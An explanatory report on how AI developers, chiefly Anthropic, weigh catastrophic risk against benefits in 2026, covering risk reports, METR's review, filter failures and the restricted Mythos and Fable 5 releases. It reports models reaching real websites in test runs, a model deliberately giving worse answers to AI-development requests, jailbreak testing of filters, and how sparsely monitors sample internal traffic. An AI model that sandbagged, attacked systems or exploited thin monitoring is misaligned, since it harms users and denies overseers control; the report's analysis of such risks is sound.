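Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. A Risk Report does not have to come before a release, because it appears on its own schedule and covers models that are already public. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis when it deploys the model, but the policy does not require this analysis to weigh benefits. So a modest upgrade could be on sale for months before Anthropic explains why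 its benefits justify its risks. The policy does not specify what Anthropic must do if it concludes that they don't, although it would presumably restrict or withdraw the model.

Anthropic still promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against users who want help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It has also kept a few commitments to delay, but these depend on what its competitors are doing. The new capability thresholds mostly mark the points at which any developer "should make a strong argument" that it has contained the danger. Anthropic recommends these to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if others don't.

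### Where thresholds and weighing disagree

Under a threshold rule, a company may not release a model if the risk is above some limit, however useful the model is. Under a weighing rule, it may release the model if the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

Suppose Lark's developer builds a successor for hospitals. It estimates a 1 in 500 chance each year that the model will help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills 10,000 people, or 20 expected deaths a year. It also estimates that better diagnoses will save 200 lives a year. If the company's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack, a threshold rule forbids the release, but a weighing rule that only compares expected deaths permits it, because the model is expected to save ten times as many lives as are lost in attacks.

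The weighing rule can be stricter than the threshold. A model with a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of causing the same attack would pass the threshold even if its only benefit was cheaper advertisements. Under the weighing rule, the company would have to explain why cheaper advertisements were worth five expected deaths a year. If the attack caused by the hospital model would kill 10 million people, the expected toll would rise to 20,000 a year, and both rules would forbid the release.

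A threshold can also lead the company to a better option. Suppose a new filter would cut the chance of an attack to 1 in 5,000 but would take a week to install. The delay would lead to about four deaths, but the filter would prevent 18 expected deaths in the first year alone. Under the threshold rule, the company must install the filter before releasing the model. A weighing rule leads to the same decision only if the company compares releasing the model now with releasing it a week later. If the company asks only whether the model does more good than harm, it can satisfy the rule and release the model immediately. Anthropic's policy requires it to describe its safeguards but not to show that no easy improvement was available.

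### The case for Anthropic's change

One argument for the change is that Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. Version 2.2 of its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, rather than rely on that judgement alone, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

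A company can sometimes weigh risks that it cannot measure precisely. In the hospital example, the developer could not reliably tell whether the chance of an attack was under 1 in 1,000 or slightly over it. But the benefits would still outweigh the risk even if the developer's estimate of the risk were several times too low.

Under a weighing rule, Anthropic still has to measure the risk, and now it has to estimate the benefits too. It also still uses thresholds for some decisions, such as when it must commission an external review, and these have caused the same measurement problem. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, a model that dramatically speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much, because the overall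 pace stays the same.

Anthropic can also point to rules that worked badly. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this deadline led its teams to run tests often rather than improve them. It once technically broke the policy by finishing three days late because staff were improving the tests. The same policy required a safety margin that Anthropic's methods could not measure with any confidence. Anthropic fixed these mistakes of detail in 2024 without dropping its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, so they are better evidence for revising a threshold rule than for replacing it. Its later complaint that fixed lists of safeguards are "overly rigid" for models it has not yet built is stronger, since nobody knows exactly what those models will need.

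Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that risk depends on several developers, so if one careful company paused alone, the world might be less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now requires it to publish an argument for why the remaining risk is worth taking, whereas under version 2.2 it could release a model just by showing that it had the right safeguards. At least 200 employees must also see each Risk Report without redactions, so people who know the company well can check whether the public version is misleading.

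### The case against it

The danger of a weighing rule is that a company with high enough hopes can justify almost anything. Suppose a developer believes that its next model will save a million lives a year by speeding up medical research. It could then accept a one in ten chance each year of a disaster that kills five million people, because the expected toll is 500,000 deaths a year. Most people would want to stop that release even if the arithmetic were correct. Anthropic's policy sets no limit on the risk that large enough benefits could justify. It also does not specify how to compare deaths with economic gains, or how sure the company must be that the benefits will arrive.

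The company also weighs the benefits against the risks itself, although it earns money from a release and much of the risk falls on other people. This matters even if its executives are honest. They probably joined because they expected AI to do a great deal of good, and they know its benefits from their own work, but they have only modelled the catastrophe. When Anthropic relies on a comparison with its competitors, the benefits it must discuss include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy, so the company's success can count as a reason for accepting risk.

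Defenders of the change could reply that threshold rules also leave the decision to companies. OpenAI decides what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Anthropic decided what was "acceptable". Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expects some people to be upset that the company is moving away from "hard commitments". He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

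This is a fair point about the worth of the old promises, but outsiders can at least see when a company breaks or changes a threshold. Anyone can compare OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" with the work it continued on Astra, and ask for an explanation. Critics of a risk-benefit determination can say that Anthropic judged badly, but they will rarely be able to show that it broke its own rule. As Anthropic made clear in April 2026, it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is wise, but version 2.2 required it to pause in some cases.

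A company could both keep a limit and weigh the benefits, as Microsoft's framework requires. The hospital developer would then have to wait a week for the filter, and the company with the cheap advertisements would still have to explain why they were worth five deaths a year.

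## What reasons have developers given for accepting a small risk of catastrophe?

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first argument weighing the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of its work. In this brief argument, the company judged that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in each of four areas, listed the good it could do by staying among the leading AI developers, and concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test. The argument is hardest to sustain for biological weapons. Anthropic has called AI-assisted biological attacks "low-probability/high-impact", so the company must decide whether to accept the risk without being able to observe how often such attacks occur.

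### The February 2026 Risk Report

Two of the four threats in the report involve weapons. In one, a person or small group with few resources uses a model to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. In the other, a better-funded team, perhaps with its own experts, creates a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The other two threats are sabotage by a model, and automated research that speeds up technology so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. Anthropic rated all four again in August.

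| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (Anthropic later corrected this to low) | Low |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |

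Anthropic weighed these risks against three kinds of benefit that it says depend on its being a leading developer. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It can develop safety practices that are cheap enough for competitors to copy. And it can tell governments and the public what AI systems can do, with more credibility than an outsider would have. It added that this part of the report might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

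In February, then, the case for accepting the risk depended almost entirely on whether the ratings were right, because nearly any benefit will outweigh a risk if it really is very low.

For novel weapons, Anthropic relied on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The test results were mixed. When PhD-level experts used the model to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, the protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 would be enough to rule out serious danger. But the model scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology with harmless organisms, on which people with PhDs scored 0.14, and it passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet determined in detail which kinds of help would matter most to an attacker, so it is hard to say whether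 the virus protocols or the creative biology should count for more.

The report also describes one decision in which Anthropic weighed a particular safeguard against its drawbacks. Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, block requests for help with known weapons. It had not extended them to everything that might help with a novel weapon, because doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. Anthropic was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would be worth what society would lose. This is a real reason, and a biologist whose ordinary questions keep getting blocked would probably agree. But Anthropic did not estimate how much research the wider filters would hold back or how much risk they would remove.

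Anthropic also accepted a fault it had already found. In a separate report that month, it disclosed that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given a little help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic called the risk low but not negligible.

### METR's check on one of the ratings

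The evaluation group METR reviewed the February rating for automated research and accepted its conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Opus 4.6 had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a million.

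Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. METR also objected that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without automating the whole job, if it ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction. Better survey questions would not fix this problem.

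METR concluded that the risk was very low mostly because of evidence from other sources. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This is decent evidence about Opus 4.6, but the public use came after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release the model.

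METR did not review the two sections on weapons. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but it did not use that right or ask for redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the cybersecurity incidents but maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". It had asked its model Mythos 5 to review a draft of the report with access to internal documents and messages. Anthropic published the review, which describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

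Anthropic's argument about misalignment is more formal than its arguments about weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's guide to the argument, explains that the company divides misalignment into types and considers how likely each is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company would fail to prevent. Most of the answers depend on the claim that Anthropic's models probably can't plan and act in secret. If they can't, the fact that nobody has caught a model attempting serious sabotage is good evidence that none has tried. The guide welcomes Anthropic's attempt but calls many of the steps "hand-wavy".

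The strength of the evidence depends on how closely Anthropic monitors its models. One of its arguments is that a model trying to cause harm would need many attempts, so monitoring would catch at least one. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, points out that the incidents behind the higher rating all happened in a category of internal traffic of which one monitor samples only 0.2%. At that rate, a model would have to misbehave about 350 times for the monitor to have an even chance of sampling a single case. Other checks may catch misbehavior sooner, but they did not when models had unintended internet access in more than 141,000 test runs, three of which led to attacks on real websites. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic found these incidents only when it went back through its records after similar failures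 at OpenAI.

Anthropic was also less sure about automated research than it had been in February. It explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons because of a mistake in its safeguards. The company pays outside vendors to supply people who talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on any of these conversations. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker it worries about.

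The cause was a software setting meant for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so nobody reviewing the flags could have noticed that anything was missing.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had typed during those months. The Next Web reports these results:

- The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
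- Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them.
- All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which people were supposed to attack the model.
- Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes that serious help with a weapon would take repeated work with a model over weeks.

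This reasoning is weaker than it looks. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so short conversations did not necessarily mean little contact. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data for 30 days because weapons development may become visible only across many requests. A search that looks for harmful messages one by one could miss that pattern. Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that an attacker might be stuck on just one problem, which a single good answer could solve. None of this suggests that anyone built a weapon with Claude's help. The better argument for Anthropic's conclusion is probably that most people who rate chatbot answers for a living have no wish to build one.

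The gap matters more because it led Anthropic to revise its February risk rating. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic announced this more powerful model in the spring. For models like this, a "very low" rating describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so it depends on those safeguards working. A few contractors also obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. In February, Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk. It now rates the risk at that time as low, and thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it has not found.

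The first societal cost-benefit test used a risk estimate that Anthropic has since withdrawn. The company would no doubt have judged that it passed the test with a risk rating of "low" as well, since it did so in August. But a developer that weighs residual risk should allow for the chance that safeguards it believes are running are not, and Anthropic had not done this in February.

### The arithmetic of a novel weapon

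Anthropic left its rating for novel weapons unchanged in August but changed the threshold. In February the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" a capable team create such a weapon, and the company stated that its models lacked this ability. By August the threshold was the ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company now says that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give relevant attackers significant uplift, so the newer models might well have crossed the old threshold.

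Anthropic supported the rating by dividing the catastrophe into steps and giving a range for each. Mowshowitz reports the ranges, and the last two rows below show the results of multiplying them.

| Step | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| A particular actor attempts to make the weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon within a decade, deliberately or by accident | 5% | 20% |
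| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Anthropic's totals for a decade range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. Both ends are ten times the product for a single actor, which suggests that the company assumed about ten actors. The number of actors matters as much as any of the percentages, because twenty actors would double the risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a similar model with six parameters, the first of which is the number of people or groups with the means and the intent.

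The totals differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19, so suppose it would kill 100 million people. The low total amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a decade and the high total to two million. Their geometric mean, 1 in 1,000, gives 100,000 expected deaths a decade. All of these figures carry the label "low", so a reader who knew only the label would have little idea how much risk Anthropic was accepting. The company does deserve credit for publishing ranges that make the problem visible.

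It is also unclear how much of this risk comes from AI. If the ranges describe a world without AI, the risk from Anthropic's models is whatever they add to it. Models that raised every actor's chance of success by half would add at most 1 in 100 per decade. If the ranges already include help from AI, the models' share is part of the total, and nobody can judge the release without separating out that share. Mowshowitz asks whether the chance of success isn't "a function of the uplift AI would provide". He would put the risk above Anthropic's high figure even without AI.

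He also objects that a government that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try, so the first two percentages should rise together. If better models tripled both, the risk would rise ninefold. He finds the range for use "crazy low", given the history of accidents. And he distrusts the method of multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely events, especially as there are only three and Anthropic thinks the first is probably happening already.

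Anthropic published evidence on that first step a month later. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company said it had blocked work that could have led to biological weapons. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who saw the report before publication, described the cases as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If one actor is certain to attempt a novel weapon, Anthropic's other two ranges give a risk of between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50 a decade from that actor alone. However, working on biological weapons does not necessarily mean attempting one worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic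 blocked the work it found.

### How much do models help?

Researchers measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Early results varied. In a trial for Anthropic, participants with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to *AI and biological risk*, a review of such tests. Anthropic considered this uplift low enough for the risk to be acceptable, but too high to rule out a need for stronger safeguards. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3 when people with little or moderate skill planned a chemical or biological attack.

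When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it therefore applied the stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional" step (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The company was saying that the model might be dangerous but that it had contained the danger. In February 2026, it gave a different reason about Opus 4.6 and novel weapons, saying that the model was not yet capable enough to be dangerous.

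Making a virus is harder than writing a plan for one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, which was no significant difference.

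The result is reassuring about those models, but less so than it first appears, because so few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mowshowitz writes that an uplift of about 1.4 would not worry him much. He worries about models that speed up the work tenfold or let people do things they could not otherwise do.

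The trial also cannot show how much later models would help the same novices, because the participants used models from before Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It included no one like the expert team in Anthropic's novel-weapons scenario, who would already know how to do the laboratory work and might want help with design instead.

Developers have often taken comfort from the idea that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, which people learn through hands-on practice and can't get from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this comfort is unwarranted. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn more from instructions than experts expect. However, building a bomb is different from making a virus,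 and most novices studied in the laboratory failed with or without AI.

The evidence on novel weapons consists largely of experts' impressions. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialists a well-funded team would need. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Slow tests are a problem for a company that releases models every few months, because it may be tempted to assume that earlier results still hold.

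### How other developers word their acceptance

OpenAI's reasons look more like Anthropic's reasons for Opus 4. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would apply the safeguards meant for such a model as a precaution. It again relied on its safeguards when it released Astra a year later. OpenAI did not argue in either case that the model's benefits justified the remaining risk, and its framework does not require it to.

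A developer could also meet Google DeepMind's requirement for a safety case, or xAI's pass marks, without mentioning a benefit. One advantage is that developers can't use promised benefits, such as a cure for cancer, to excuse falling short of the standard. But some risk always remains after the safeguards, and a company that reports only that it has met its standard doesn't tell the public why that risk is worth accepting. The reason is presumably that the model is useful and people will pay for it, which may justify a risk of one in a billion but not one in a thousand.

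OpenAI drew complaints for releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.4, without its own system card. A card for a weaker version is poor evidence about a stronger one, because the two are most likely to differ in their dangerous abilities.

### What are the benefits worth?

Anthropic says what benefits it thinks society gets in return, but mostly doesn't measure them. Its February report says that nonprofits get discounts of 70–75% and that more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures measure activity and don't show whether the scientists discovered anything. The developer in the hypothetical hospital example could compare 200 lives saved each year with 20 expected deaths. Anthropic has published no comparable estimate of lives saved, and the closest it has come to estimating expected deaths is its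 ranges for novel weapons.

Some of the benefits would be very hard to measure, such as the number of lives a company saves by giving sensible advice on an AI safety bill. Anthropic also made its task harder by counting only the benefits it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which excludes a medical discovery that a rival's model would also have led to. This standard is stricter than companies usually set themselves, and it is fair if they also count only the marginal risk. Anthropic describes both marginal and absolute risk for each threat, but the short passage where it makes its determination does not specify which one the benefits must outweigh.

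The larger difficulty is that the benefit to society comes through a benefit to the company. Anthropic claims that its development and deployment pass the test "by keeping our company in position" to do useful things. On this argument, a release brings in money and keeps the company at the front of the industry, which gives it influence that it then uses well. Each step is plausible, but the same argument would support almost any profitable release, even of a model that did little good for anyone, as long as the company later used its influence well.

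Several of the benefits Anthropic lists also reduce the risk from AI, including its methods for stopping jailbreaks, its tests for dangerous behaviour and its research on misaligned models. These are worth having if other developers adopt them, and Anthropic can point to alignment tools that are now widely used. But if a method only makes Claude safer, Anthropic has already counted it in the low risk rating and can't count it again as a benefit. The company also acknowledges, as a caveat to the whole assessment, that it may be speeding up its rivals.

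Anthropic had expected the benefits to matter more if its risk ratings rose. By August, three of the four ratings were higher than the ones it had published in February, and it again concluded that it passed. Mowshowitz writes of this verdict, "They would think that. Obviously they cannot be objective about this." His summary of the new list of benefits includes the delayed release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to allow some military and surveillance uses, its support for safety laws, and its publication of reports like this one. He grants that several of these have some merit, but finds them "far short of what we would have hoped".

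Anthropic could answer that it never claimed to be a neutral judge, and that it publishes its reasoning so that others can criticise it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, lists the Risk Reports and the move towards external review among his reasons for being excited about the new version. This defence has some merit. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now says he is grateful for them, because the company revealed embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet. The public knows about the missing filters, the miscounted survey answer and the factor of 400 because Anthropic published enough detail for people to check.

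But a published argument can still be weak, and critics cannot change the outcome. Neither the two reports nor the policy behind them specifies when the benefits would no longer justify the risk. Anthropic wrote in February that it did not see its place at the front of the industry as something to preserve "at all costs", but it did not say which costs would be too high. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, including the sections on weapons that METR had not examined in February, but it had not done so by the time Anthropic published the report.

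## When have foreseen harms led a developer to restrict or withhold a model?

In the invented hospital example, the developer could get nearly all of the model's benefits more safely by waiting a week for a filter. Real developers have sometimes made similar choices, by giving a model to a few users first or releasing it without its most dangerous abilities.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that the worry was reasonable at the time because OpenAI didn't know what it had.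 By his count, the next model that a developer at first kept from the public entirely was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, seven years later.

### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them. Anthropic described only flaws that had already been fixed. For many of the others, it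 published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

A software company can use the same ability to find its own flaws before a criminal does. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. This was an attempt to get one of the model's benefits at lower risk, but people who wanted the model for medical research or ordinary programming had to wait.

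Anthropic's formal policy did not require it to withhold Mythos, as the company acknowledged in the model's system card. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks that the policy did cover to be low. Mowshowitz calls it alarming that the policy missed the danger, especially as Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the new version of the policy in February. The decision therefore reflects well on Anthropic's judgement in April but is very little evidence that its rules are adequate. Because the company withheld Mythos at its own discretion, it could also choose to release its next model.

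### The complaint about a missing risk discussion

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis. The discussion was due when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and also within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published one on 7 April, but its staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February and the launch partners for several weeks.

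*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, argues that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic cites that rule in its system card when explaining why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. The post argues that if giving the model to 40 more organisations was public, then giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies was public too. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that a member of the public can use the model, which no member of the public could. The post expresses less certainty about the rule on internal use, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic "determines" that a model qualifies, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. Anthropic revised the rule in May, but the 30 days still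 begin the same way.

If this was a breach, it was a small one. The document was at most some weeks late, and the post itself describes the dispute as mostly nitpicking, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. But the delay mattered most for the launch partners. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk that the model itself would misbehave as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Large, careful companies are good candidates for a restricted release meant to prevent misuse, but they are among the worst if the model might sabotage its users, because so much of the internet depends on their software. Unless Anthropic briefed them privately, the partners took on that risk before they could read Anthropic's assessment of it.

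### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Access to models of this class changed several times in 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally | Staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Project Glasswing | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic expanded the project | About 150 more organisations, once they met its security requirements |
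| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public, with filters; Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity filters |
| 12 June | The US government imposed export controls | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| 26 June to 1 July | The government allowed access again | Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back, then the public got Fable 5 back |
| 6 October | Anthropic expanded its vetting programme | Security professionals, in three tiers |

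Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that Anthropic and, as far as it knew, every other developer "have yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

The case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts that model's hacking ability modestly above that of Mythos Preview. Defenders were also still working through the more than 10,000 serious flaws that the first partners had found, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck.

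These filters are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

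Anthropic had probably done most of the work on the safeguards before 2 June. It later said that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch, and outside groups had been testing them for weeks. If so, the 2 June statement was already nearly out of date when it was published. The company may also have relaxed its standard. In the launch post it recalled having promised to wait for safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse", but then described a more modest goal of making jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. That may be the best that anyone can achieve. But Anthropic had not specified in its April announcement what test result would be good enough, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards met the original standard.

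Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release the model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Commercial interests and greater confidence in the guardrails may both have influenced the timing. Penn's explanation would have been easier to check if Anthropic had set a pass mark for the guardrails in April.

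### What the filters cost legitimate users

Anthropic reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they mainly affect a few professions. If 3% of sessions concern biology or chemistry, the filters could interrupt every one of them and the average could still be below 5%. Anthropic in fact arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

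In February the company had declined to widen its biological filters in this way because this might hold back useful research. By June it was more worried about well-funded attackers, and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and outperformed specialised models without explicit training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

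The wider filters also do less harm to users than they would have in February. When a biologist's request sets off a filter, Opus 4.8 answers it in place of Fable 5, so she loses only the difference between the two models and is no worse off than before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters to release the model sooner, and for most users this was better than waiting for precise ones. It planned to give a small number of biology researchers access without the biology filters, which would recover some of the lost benefit.

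Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their conversations with these models for 30 days. The company acknowledged that this change had "real costs" in its dealings with them.

One filter covered work on building advanced AI systems, and it is the hardest to justify as protection for the public. Anthropic explained in the system card that it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to such requests. Two days after the release, Anthropic had an Opus model answer them instead, as with the other filters. The concern about rivals may be sincere, but Anthropic elsewhere in the card calls these measures "competitive use safeguards", and they would also protect its own lead.

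### The government's three-week suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the decision. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that no leading developer could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that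 blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that, after the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

If Anthropic's account is right, programmers now put up with extra interruptions to block a technique that gave attackers nothing new. Outsiders have little to check this account against, since Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, although they could still use older models. But it showed how quickly a company can withdraw a model whose weights it has not released.

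### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

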